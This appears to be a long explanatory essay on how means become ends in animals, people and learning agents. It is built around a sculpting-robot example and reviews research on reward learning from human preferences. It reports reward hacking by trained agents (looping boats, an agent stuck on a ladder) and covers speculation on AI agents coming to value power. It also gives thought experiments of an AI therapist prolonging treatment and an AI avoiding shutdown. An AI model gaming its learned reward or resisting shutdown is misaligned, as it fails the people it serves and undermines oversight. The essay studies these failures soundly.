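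By round 4 the sculpture acts partly as a reward. The robot expected 0.125 from the marble and now has a sculpture with a stored value of 0.5, and this improvement raises the marble's stored value before Alice has seen the piece. Psychologists call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer. The sculpture's value came from the smile, but the stored number doesn't record its source.

### Six more sculptures

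Now suppose the sculpture's stored value is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot could cook dinner instead, which is worth 0.5. Alice stops enjoying sculptures altogether. Each new piece has no reward and leads to nothing of value, so the error is 0 + 0 − V, and the stored number loses a tenth of itself:

0.9 → 0.81 → 0.729 → 0.656 → 0.590 → 0.531 → 0.478

The robot makes six more sculptures before the number falls below 0.5 and it starts cooking.

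Another robot could recalculate the sculpture's value each time it has to choose, using a model of what leads to what and how much each outcome is worth. Yudkowsky's decision system works this way. Once this robot learns that Alice no longer likes sculptures, the value it calculates drops from 0.9 to 0, and it cooks dinner without making another sculpture.

Researchers call the storing robot *model-free* and the recomputing robot *model-based*. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a popular theory that animals and people use both methods in parallel. Recomputing seems clearly better in the example, but it takes longer and uses up attention. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes an account in which the model-based system controls behavior when its greater accuracy is worth the extra time and attention. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal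 ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* summarizes an earlier proposal by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, in which control goes to whichever system's predictions of the outcome are less uncertain. This favors the model early on and the stored values after a lot of practice.

The number of wasted sculptures depends on the learning rate. The storing robot wastes one at a rate of 0.5 and 59 at a rate of 0.01. The number also depends on how many steps separate the sculpture from Alice's reaction. Suppose each piece is unveiled before Alice reacts, and the robot has also stored 0.9 for the unveiling. The sculpture's number now falls only as the unveiling's number falls, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the robot makes 15 more pieces before it switches. With another step in between, it makes 25.

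All of these delays end as long as the robot keeps learning from Alice's reactions, because the stored number eventually drops below 0.5. Storage alone therefore can't produce a lasting replacement, in which the robot carves for a bored Alice indefinitely. One of two further things has to happen for that.

A robot that carves sculptures for Alice may keep carving after she loses interest for two reasons. The first is that it stops learning, either because its learning rate falls to zero or because it sends its work to a warehouse and never finds out what Alice thinks of it. The second is that the sculpture gets a reward of its own. Suppose the robot originally values carving at 0.9, with 0.6 coming from a reward for the sculpture itself and 0.3 from Alice. When she loses interest, the value sinks toward 0.6 and never reaches 0.5, where the robot would switch, so it carves forever although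 its learning works perfectly. If the sculpture's own reward were only 0.4, the robot would still switch, after 16 pieces. Strictly speaking, only the robot with a reward for sculptures has intrinsified them. The robot with the warehouse just hasn't learned that Alice lost interest.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists cannot read the values stored in a rat's brain, so they use the *devaluation test*. They make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal still pursues the means to it.

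Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers create this kind of aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill after it eats. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

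In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness in general can't explain this, because the control rats also had an aversion, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now brought bad food, because pressing brought no food. They apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. An agent that only stores values for its actions can't do that, because without food its stored value for pressing would fall at the same rate in both groups.

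In the sculptor's version, Alice is away and can't react to new sculptures, and her sister phones to say that Alice is sick of them. A sculptor who recomputes the value of carving would carve less after the call, but one who relies on a stored value would carve as much as before.

Filling up on a food can devalue it, as illness can. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a test in which mice had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavored drink before they could press the lever. The drink was the flavor they had earned in training on one day and a different flavor on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had earned.

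With enough practice, this sensitivity can disappear. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After the food became aversive, the first group pressed much less, but the second group pressed about as much as before. Psychologists call the second group's behavior a *habit*, meaning the situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

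Repetition doesn't fully explain how habits form. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food had become aversive, which showed that pressing had not become a habit. When rats can press throughout a long session, as is usual, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create one. The difference was how predictable the food was. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, but rats that could earn it during only half the tones did not.

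Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can rely on the reward. This doesn't always hold, since rats formed habits under either reward schedule when the signal was the lever sliding into the box. But if people are similar, a sculptor whose every piece delights Alice may stop thinking about her sooner than one who pleases her half the time.

The test can also mislead. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 31 training sessions and responded to it after 16, as expected. But other rats ignored it after only two or eight sessions. These rats also didn't favor the lever they had trained on over an unfamiliar one, so they are very unlikely to have had a well-practiced habit. Similarly, a sculptor who keeps carving after the phone call may have forgotten that the point was to please Alice,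 or may never have understood it.

### Whether the bad news gets through

If habits come from stored value, they should weaken when the animal meets the bad outcome again. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports a test of this. Rats were given a lever that had earlier delivered a food that made them ill. While the lever delivered nothing, they pressed it as often as before, but they visited the food tray less, so they had evidently learned to dislike the food. When the lever delivered the food again, the control rats pressed less. This fits the six-sculpture example, which predicts that behavior will change only after it has bad results.

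Other rats in the study received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. They kept pressing about as often as rats that still liked the food, even after the food returned. Dopamine neurons appear to signal errors like the one in the temporal-difference formula, so the drug may have prevented the correction. If so, the replacement lasted in these rats because learning had stopped, although the drug could have worked in some other way.

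Habits may be reversible even without this kind of relearning. Bouton describes evidence that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action sensitive to its outcome again. He concludes that a habit inhibits goal-directed control but doesn't erase it. A month in a different studio might make the sculptor think about Alice again.

Agents that recompute can also act on outdated values, because they have to store what each outcome is worth. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The reward was water at first, and sugar water in one final training session. Half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, right after that session.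 The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without reward the next day, the rats that had been injected right after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

In a further experiment, every rat received the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did cut back on the earlier action. They had not performed it in the meantime, so they could not have learned that it now led to something unpleasant. It seems they knew all along that the action led to sugar water but relied on an old estimate of how much they liked it until they tasted it again. The sculptor might likewise hear from Alice's sister that Alice is bored, understand what this implies, and keep carving until they see Alice yawn.

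The rat experiments therefore support the stored-value account fairly well, at least as an explanation of delay. None of them shows a rat that has come to want lever presses for their own sake.

### Raccoons that would not give up their coins

A better candidate comes from Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for zoos, shops and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the failures.

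The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin. When the Brelands added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. It received no food for this, but the rubbing got worse over time, and the Brelands had to give up their plan for a display with a piggy bank.

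Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins, usually after weeks or months of good work. A pig would run eagerly to each coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, root at it and toss it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one pig no longer earned enough to eat in a day. Some chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide to earn food. About a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor instead.

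Stored value can't fully explain the raccoon's behavior, even though the raccoon seemed to want the coin for its own sake rather than as a means of getting food. A learner that has attached food value to coins should hurry to put them in the box, because the food comes next. If it delays and no food arrives, the error should make delaying less attractive. Yet the raccoon's rubbing and the pigs' rooting increased.

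Breland and Breland explain these cases by instinct. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help them remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root for food. The Brelands call this pattern *instinctive drift*, in which learned behavior gradually gives way to an instinctive behavior the animal uses to get food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that the food-related behavior began before the food arrived, in response to objects that had meant nothing to the animals. They compare this to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal because food follows it. On this reading, the coin became a sign of food, and the raccoon began to handle it like food.

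The misbehavior became more intense when the Brelands made their animals hungrier, which counts against the miser interpretation. If the pigs had wanted the coins for reasons independent of food, extra hunger should have sent them to the bank faster. The coins' attraction seems to have depended on the animals' appetite throughout. The Brelands didn't try a devaluation test, which would show whether a raccoon kept fondling its coins after it had lost all interest in the food. If it did, the case for intrinsification would be much stronger.

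The raccoon example shows that a means can have attractions of its own. A sculptor who starts carving to please Alice may find they like the feel of the stone. That pleasure doesn't come from her smile, so it won't fade when she stops smiling.

### Money, the sea and the rule book

Philosophers noticed intrinsification in people long before anyone tested it in animals. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), observes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to have money more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill treats fame and power the same way.

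Mill used the example to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people ultimately want. Critics objected that some people want virtue for its own sake. Mill agreed, but replied that for these people virtue has become a part of their happiness, just as money has for the miser. In terms of Wiggins's distinction, a cause of the end has become a constituent of it. Mill didn't think this was always a mistake. He thought the love of money could make a person harmful to others, but that the love of virtue for its own sake was about the best thing a person could have. If the sculptor comes to love carving but still cares about Alice, she may lose nothing. Intrinsification leads to replacement only if the sculptor keeps carving when it no longer does Alice any good.

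In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea, though he may now be a rich banker. Another is a craftsman who feels compelled to do careful work even though his income and other people's praise no longer depend on it.

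Allport's examples are believable, but they don't show what causes the independence. The sailor may always have enjoyed the wind and the company, so that going to sea was rewarding in itself. His longing could also come from an outdated value estimate. A temporal-difference learner corrects its estimate for a state only when it visits that state, so a sailor who has become a banker and never goes to sea doesn't find out that it no longer rewards him. One could test this by sending him back for a few months without pay. If his longing fades, it came from the old estimate. The craftsman is a better example for Allport, because he works every day and has had many chances to notice that careful work no longer pays.

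In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton describes a similar pattern in organizations, a "displacement of goals" in which officials first follow rules as a means and later treat them as ends in themselves. His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew over the South Pole on Richard Byrd's expedition. The authorities refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. He had spent his absence at an American base as a member of an American expedition, so the refusal does not seem to have served any purpose of the residence rule.

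Merton attributes officials' attachment to rules mainly to training and incentives, not to slow learning. An organization needs reliable officials, so it trains them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires. Promotions and pensions also depend on obedience, so an official who follows a pointless rule is often doing what the organization rewards. This resembles the robot with a reward of its own for sculptures, except that the official's reward comes from outside, and the official may not have intrinsified anything. If the organization stopped rewarding obedience, some officials would start using their judgment. Others would probably still insist on the five years, and only they would have come to value the rules for their own sake.

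### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers have studied a related mistake in experiments. Companies often use measures such as survey scores to track a strategy that is hard to observe, like making customers happy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it *surrogation* when managers act as though the measure were the strategy. For example, a manager might be pleased with a higher survey score without asking whether customers are any happier.

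Choi and colleagues predicted that surrogation would be most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of the strategy, and less common when it depends on several. Two experiments supported this. They based the prediction on the psychological theory of *attribute substitution*, according to which people often replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a manager might answer "What was the score?" instead of "Are customers happy?" Several measures may help because they can give conflicting results, which reminds the manager that none of them is the strategy itself.

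Pay makes these results harder to interpret. A manager who earns a bonus for the survey score has good reason to pursue it, even if they understand the strategy perfectly. The manager's terminal goal may be the money, and the score does lead to it. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because *Surrogation*, a later experimental study, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even with no pay attached. It also found support for the theory that thinking in terms of the measure takes less mental effort than thinking about the strategy. This fits the idea that agents store values because recomputing them takes effort.

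Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers who helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation, which means treating the measures of a strategy as if they were the strategy itself. The strategy may have been clearer in their minds, or they may have cared more about it.

The experiments show that people readily substitute a measure for the thing it stands for, but not that the managers had come to want high scores for their own sake. Surrogation is mainly a confusion about what the score means, and a manager may well correct it once someone points it out. A sculptor who makes the same mistake treats a full shelf as if it were Alice's happiness, and a reminder of Alice could probably correct this.

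### Could an AI agent come to want power for its own sake?

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that the same process could give AI agents goals that nobody intended. They discuss it as one possible cause of goal drift, and call this the most speculative part of their paper.

People aren't born wanting money, but experiments suggest that receiving it activates the brain's reward system in the same way as pleasant tastes and smells. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the brain learns to associate money with the satisfaction of buying things, until getting money triggers the reward signal even if the person buys nothing. Reinforcement learning, like human learning, strengthens behavior that leads to reward, so if some condition often accompanies an AI agent's success, the agent might come to seek that condition for its own sake. Hendrycks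 and colleagues are especially concerned about power, because it helps with almost any task.

The brain's response to money shows that money has acquired value, which everyone accepts, but not that money has become an end. A brain that only stored the value of money would also respond when money arrived, just as the robot's expectations rise when it finishes a sculpture that Alice hasn't seen. To show that money has become an end, researchers would need something like a devaluation test, such as offering people money that they know they can never spend.

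The comparison with reinforcement learning has a similar gap. The temporal-difference formula updates V but not r. If power often accompanies success, the agent's stored value for power will rise, but its reward function will still assign no reward to power. If power stops being useful, the errors will bring the stored value back down. Intrinsification in the strict sense needs another process that turns stored value into reward, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe one for AI systems. Such a process could arise if a designer added a small reward for each sculpture to speed up training, or if a system learned its reward function from people and mistook their means for their ends.

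Hendrycks and colleagues also describe agents that learned to play hide and seek. The hiders received a reward only for evading the seekers, but they learned to build shelters from nearby objects. This shows that training can produce a useful means without rewarding it directly. To find out whether the hiders had come to value shelters in themselves, one would have to remove the seekers and see whether the hiders kept building. A later section discusses tests of this kind.

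They add that goals can drift in this way only if agents keep adapting after training, which they expect because adaptive agents are more useful. But an agent that keeps learning can also correct a stored value that has gone out of date, while one that has stopped learning can neither correct its values nor acquire new goals. Suppose training leaves a robot with a stored value of 0.9 for sculptures, and its designers then fix its learning rate at zero. If it acts only on stored values, it will carve for a bored Alice for as long as it runs, just as it would if it had intrinsified that value and so had a reward for sculptures.

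The analogy is perhaps most convincing for power itself, though not because of intrinsification. A stored value falls only when the means yields less than expected, which rarely happens with power. Alice can get tired of sculptures, but an agent with many varied tasks will find money, computing resources and access useful for most of them. Its high estimate of power would therefore last a long time without any change to its reward function, and meanwhile nobody could tell from its behavior whether it wanted power as a means or as an end. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that an agent can have good reason to seek power purely as a means, so an agent could be dangerous without intrinsifying anything.

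Intrinsification would change what the agent does when the power is no longer useful. Suppose the robot has talked Alice's brother into giving it control of his savings so that it can buy marble. If it wants the money only to please Alice, it has no reason to keep it once nothing it can buy would make her happier, but if it has come to want the money for its own sake, it will still try to keep it.

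## How learning from human choices turns means into ends

A machine that learns its reward function from human choices can have a reward for sculptures from the start. If people choose sculptures for the results they expect, the machine may infer that people want sculptures for their own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, opens with a woman, also called Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. When she chooses vegetables over ice cream, the assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables more or would rather have ice cream but cares about her health. If she enjoys vegetables more, it should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

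A wrong guess about dinner does little harm, but the paper shows that in some environments even a small mistake of this kind keeps a machine from ever reaching the goal. This happens even though the machine is rewarded for the steps that people value on the way to the goal, which one might expect to lead it there.

### Mixing reward with value

The paper measures conflation by how far the learned reward has moved from the true reward toward value. Let r be the true reward function, V the value function, and r̂ the proxy that the machine learns. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if there is a positive number c and a number k such that, in every state,

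c × r̂(state) + k = (1 − β) × r(state) + β × V(state)

Here β is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value function, apart from its scale and starting point. The numbers c and k allow for this because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, doesn't change which policy is best. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.)

The machine in the paper runs forever, so the sum of its future rewards may be infinite. The paper therefore judges a policy by its average reward per step. If r\* is the average under the best policy, value counts only how far each reward is above or below r\*:

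V(state) = r(state) − r\* + expected V(next state)

### The sculpture that never gets finished

The paper's main example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. For the robot that Alice's brother built, these are an ordinary day, a day of carving and the unveiling of a sculpture. An ordinary day has a reward of 0. Each ordinary day there is a probability ε that a block of marble arrives and the robot starts carving. A carving day has a reward of −1, because Alice has to put up with noise and dust. The next day the robot can either unveil the sculpture or go on carving the same block. An unveiling delights Alice and has a large reward, M, after which ordinary days begin again.

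Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01, so marble takes 100 days to arrive on average. If the robot finishes every piece, a full cycle takes about 102 days and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The true average is 19/102, or about 0.19 a day, and no policy does better.

Now suppose the robot has learned a proxy that is correct except that it assigns 1 to a carving day instead of −1. The values in this table are relative to an ordinary day:

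| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carving day | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Unveiling | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

A carving day has nearly the same value as an unveiling, because the unveiling can follow the next day. The proxy includes only a little of this value. With β = 0.1, a carving day would get 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96 and an unveiling would get 19.98, so the degree of conflation is about 0.1.

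Under the proxy, finishing every piece scores 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while carving the same block forever scores 1 a day. A robot that maximizes the proxy will therefore never unveil anything, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. A robot that did nothing would have served Alice better, averaging 0. She would still be delighted by a finished sculpture, and under the proxy an unveiling still scores 20 times as much as a day of carving. The robot keeps carving because an unveiling commits it to about 100 more days of waiting.

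With a shorter wait, the same proxy does no harm. If ε is 1/15, marble arrives after 15 days on average and a full cycle takes 17:

| | True average, 100-day wait | Proxy average, 100-day wait | True average, 15-day wait | Proxy average, 15-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every piece | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Carves one block forever | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Unveilings now come often enough that finishing earns 21/17, or about 1.24 a day by the proxy, which beats 1. In general, if an ordinary day has a proxy reward of 0, the robot gets stuck when the proxy reward for a carving day is positive and exceeds

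ε × M / (1 + ε)

With the 15-day wait, this threshold is 1.25, so a proxy reward of 1 is safe but 1.3 is not. With the 100-day wait, the threshold is only about 0.2, or one hundredth of the reward for an unveiling.

### How much conflation it takes

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses an ε below a third of the minimum degree and an M above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a minimum degree of 0.1, this means an ε below about 0.033 and an M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the robot above got stuck at about the same degree of conflation with an M of only 20.

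The theorem shows that for any given degree of conflation, there is an environment in which it is disastrous. It doesn't show that slight conflation is disastrous in any particular environment. When M is 20, the robot still finishes its sculptures if β is below about 0.06 with a 100-day wait, or below about 0.13 with a 15-day wait. If β is below 0.05, it finishes them however long the wait is, because a carving day then has a lower proxy reward than an ordinary day. Whether conflation counts as "slight" therefore depends mostly on how large and how rare the real reward is.

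The paper explains this sensitivity geometrically by treating each policy as a way of dividing time among the three states. With the 100-day wait, the robot can spend at most one day in 102 on unveilings. Its main choice is how to divide the rest of its time between carving and ordinary days, so a small change in the reward for carving can outweigh a large reward for unveilings.

### Why the learned reward comes out as value

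In the standard method of learning from choices, people don't write down any rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The machine then looked for a reward function that would explain the answers, on the assumption that

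P(person picks clip A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards within each clip. If the sums are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either clip. If clip A's sum is higher by 2, the person picks it 88% of the time. Whatever would happen after the clips end has no place in the formula.

But people also consider what will happen after a clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. This player will often prefer a clip in which their side captures the opponent's queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends.

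Suppose Alice's brother compares two clips that start on the same ordinary day. One ends with the robot carving a block and the other with the robot idle. He dislikes the noise, but he expects a sculpture to follow, so he values the carving robot's state at 2 more than the idle robot's and picks the carving clip 88% of the time. The standard formula uses only the rewards inside the clips to account for his choices. The starting day is in both clips and cancels out, so a carving day must have a reward 2 higher than an idle day to fit the formula.

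Theorem 2 states this in general. Suppose that:

- each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state;
- the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain of other states;
- people choose by bootstrapped return;
- the machine has unlimited data.

The reward function that best fits the choices under the standard formula is then the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. More data won't correct this, because the error is in the formula.

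This value is also the one people believe a state has, even if they are mistaken. Marklund and Van Roy simulate two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid. One of them wrongly thinks that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so places a high value on all the corners. Under the standard formula, a robot would learn from this person's choices that every corner is rewarding in itself. Similarly, if Alice has grown bored and her brother hasn't noticed, his outdated belief about sculptures becomes part of the robot's reward, and watching Alice won't correct it. A later section on remedies describes Marklund and Van Roy's method for separating goals from beliefs.

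Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example. When the robot has learned value in place of reward, it carves forever for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

This condition is very weak. With the 15-day wait, M only has to exceed about 1.08, so an M of 20 easily meets it, although the milder proxy did no harm in that case. The paper proves the theorem only for single steps. For longer clips, it predicts that the standard method will learn a mixture of reward and value, with equally bad results.

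### Scoring moves instead of positions

A reward function that is really a value function misleads only some agents. If the robot looks just one day ahead, it unveils the sculpture, because unveiling leads to a state with a score of 19.8 and another day of carving leads to one with 18.6. It goes wrong only if it adds up these scores over many days, because a long series of 18.6s beats a single 19.8 followed by months of nothing.

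Chatbot training has often avoided adding up scores in this way. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), the developers of systems such as ChatGPT treated each reply as a complete task, even though a conversation has many turns. The system learned to give the reply with the highest score, and it gained nothing by prolonging a conversation to collect more. This protection would disappear if developers used the same kind of learned reward to train a system over a long series of actions.

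Knox and colleagues also have a different account of these judgments. They think people compare clips by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. They measure this for a single action by its *advantage*, which is the action's value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and a worse one has a negative advantage. For the robot with a half-finished sculpture and a 100-day wait, unveiling it has an advantage of 0. Another day of carving has an advantage of about −1.19, because it subjects Alice to another day of noise and delays everything that follows by a day.

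Knox and colleagues prove that if a machine learns the exact advantage and uses it as if it were reward, its best policies stay the same. Going round in a loop can never earn more than 0, so the machine gains nothing by putting off the goal. This result looks like the opposite of Theorem 3, but the two accounts of human choice predict exactly the same choices between clips that start in the same state and involve no luck. What the machine learns from those choices depends partly on whether its reward function can score actions or only states. A reward function that scores only states has to give high scores to promising states, such as a half-finished sculpture, while one that scores actions can give them to good moves, such as finishing it.

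In practice a machine learns the advantage only approximately, and small errors can bring the loops back. If the scores around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that maximizes the total will repeat it forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in small grid worlds. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Their performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

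### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known examples of agents stuck at a subgoal come from video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using a learned reward in place of the game's score. They also froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent increased its learned reward in ways that lowered its real score.

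In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung and never goes on to the key. In Private Eye, the agent walks back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps toward the suspect and misses, which suggests that the learned reward is also high for almost catching him. The paper treats rewarding near misses as a separate error from conflating means with ends.

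The agent on the ladder behaves like the robot that never finishes its sculpture, but the cause may be different. Theorem 2 is about people who look ahead, whereas in most of these experiments the choices came from a program that compared the points scored within each clip and didn't look ahead. The frozen reward models appear to come from those runs. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) presents the ladder as a result of human choices and credits it to Christiano and colleagues, but the ladder is in Montezuma's Revenge, one of three games that Ibarz and colleagues added later.

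Ibarz and colleagues attribute the reward for the ladder to imprecise timing. The reward model learned from clips of about 1.7 seconds, and a preference for a whole clip doesn't show which moment earned the points. If a clip includes both the ladder and the key, the model may assign some of the key's reward to the ladder. This case is therefore weak evidence that human foresight produces rewards for means, though it is good evidence of what an agent does with such a reward.

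Ibarz and colleagues told their human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators still gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but the learned reward made it valuable in itself. As a result, the agent sometimes did best under that reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior instead of exploring.

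This evidence from human choices is thin, because each game had only one run to examine and 5% to 10% of the labels were mistakes. Rewarding a means can also help. In Beamrider, agents trained on human choices did better than agents trained on the program's choices, probably because the annotators had rewarded useful steps.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When people or the program kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down a bad habit once the agent showed it often enough. New comparisons don't always prevent the problem, though. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe an agent tasked with watering tomatoes in a grid world. Despite continuing feedback, it learned to loop in the state for a single tomato, which they interpret as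 a confusion of instrumental and terminal goals. The preferences were simulated and covered whole runs, so this loop probably didn't come from human foresight either.

### When a step becomes a trap

Designers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to steer a bicycle toward a goal. It received a reward for moving closer, so it circled the goal at varying distances and never arrived. In a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, the agent received a reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles and kept hitting the same targets without completing a lap.

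These designers had a good reason to reward progress, since an agent rewarded only at the finish may take a very long time to reach it by chance. Some ways of rewarding progress are safe, such as potential-based shaping, which a later section covers.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
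- Some states have a high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The sculpture example has both, since unveilings are rare and the robot can carve every day. The player in Montezuma's Revenge can complete a level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. Alice's vegetables are different because the means keeps producing the end. If she eats them only for her health, an assistant that thinks she loves them will serve her some dull dinners, but each one will still be good for her health.

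Another example in the paper is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist an urge, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose the AI therapist learns its reward from human choices between transcripts of real sessions. It will probably learn that a minute of resistance is good in itself. A cured patient stops coming to sessions, so the AI therapist gets no more reward from them. It may therefore get the most reward by asking for the same minute of resistance over and over. A company that noticed this could correct it, but the AI therapist might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

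A similar problem could make an AI system avoid being shut down. The usual argument is that a system has reason to stay on because it can't achieve much once it is off. In the paper's version, the person wants the system to shut down, but the system has learned a reward for taking steps toward shutting down, so it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Both this case and the therapist example are thought experiments.

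### From one small example to a general claim

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a result for more complex environments to future work. Its definition of conflation also requires the learned reward to be the same mixture of reward and value in every state, which a real one probably won't be. In Pong, for example, the learned reward may include the value of hitting the ball but not the value of standing in the right place. The theorems don't cover such a case, although the paper notes that a weaker condition is enough to trap the robot in its example. The robot gets stuck whenever the reward for carving is above the threshold, wherever that reward came from.

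In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the more general problem of a very capable agent pursuing an imperfect objective. They assume that the objective stays fixed and scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The error in the objective can be of any kind and need not come from conflating means with ends.

They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first has an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward function, so it may rearrange the world beyond recognition. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the results of these two. The sculpture example shows the same pattern on a small scale, since the idle robot averages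 0 and the one that optimizes well averages −1.

Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about people's preferences an objective needs to be safe. If a designer conveys those preferences in a message of k bits, the resulting objective can't contain more than k bits of information about them. Under conditions they consider natural, a safe objective needs an impractically large number of bits, and almost any other objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

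This argument applies to far more errors than conflation, but it assumes that the agent knows its environment very well and that nobody revises the objective. Alice's brother would hear chiseling every day but see no sculptures, so he could revise the objective by lowering the reward for carving long before the first year was over. The therapist's employer might take longer to notice the problem, because each session would look like a normal early stage of treatment.

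## How training can leave an agent with only the subgoal

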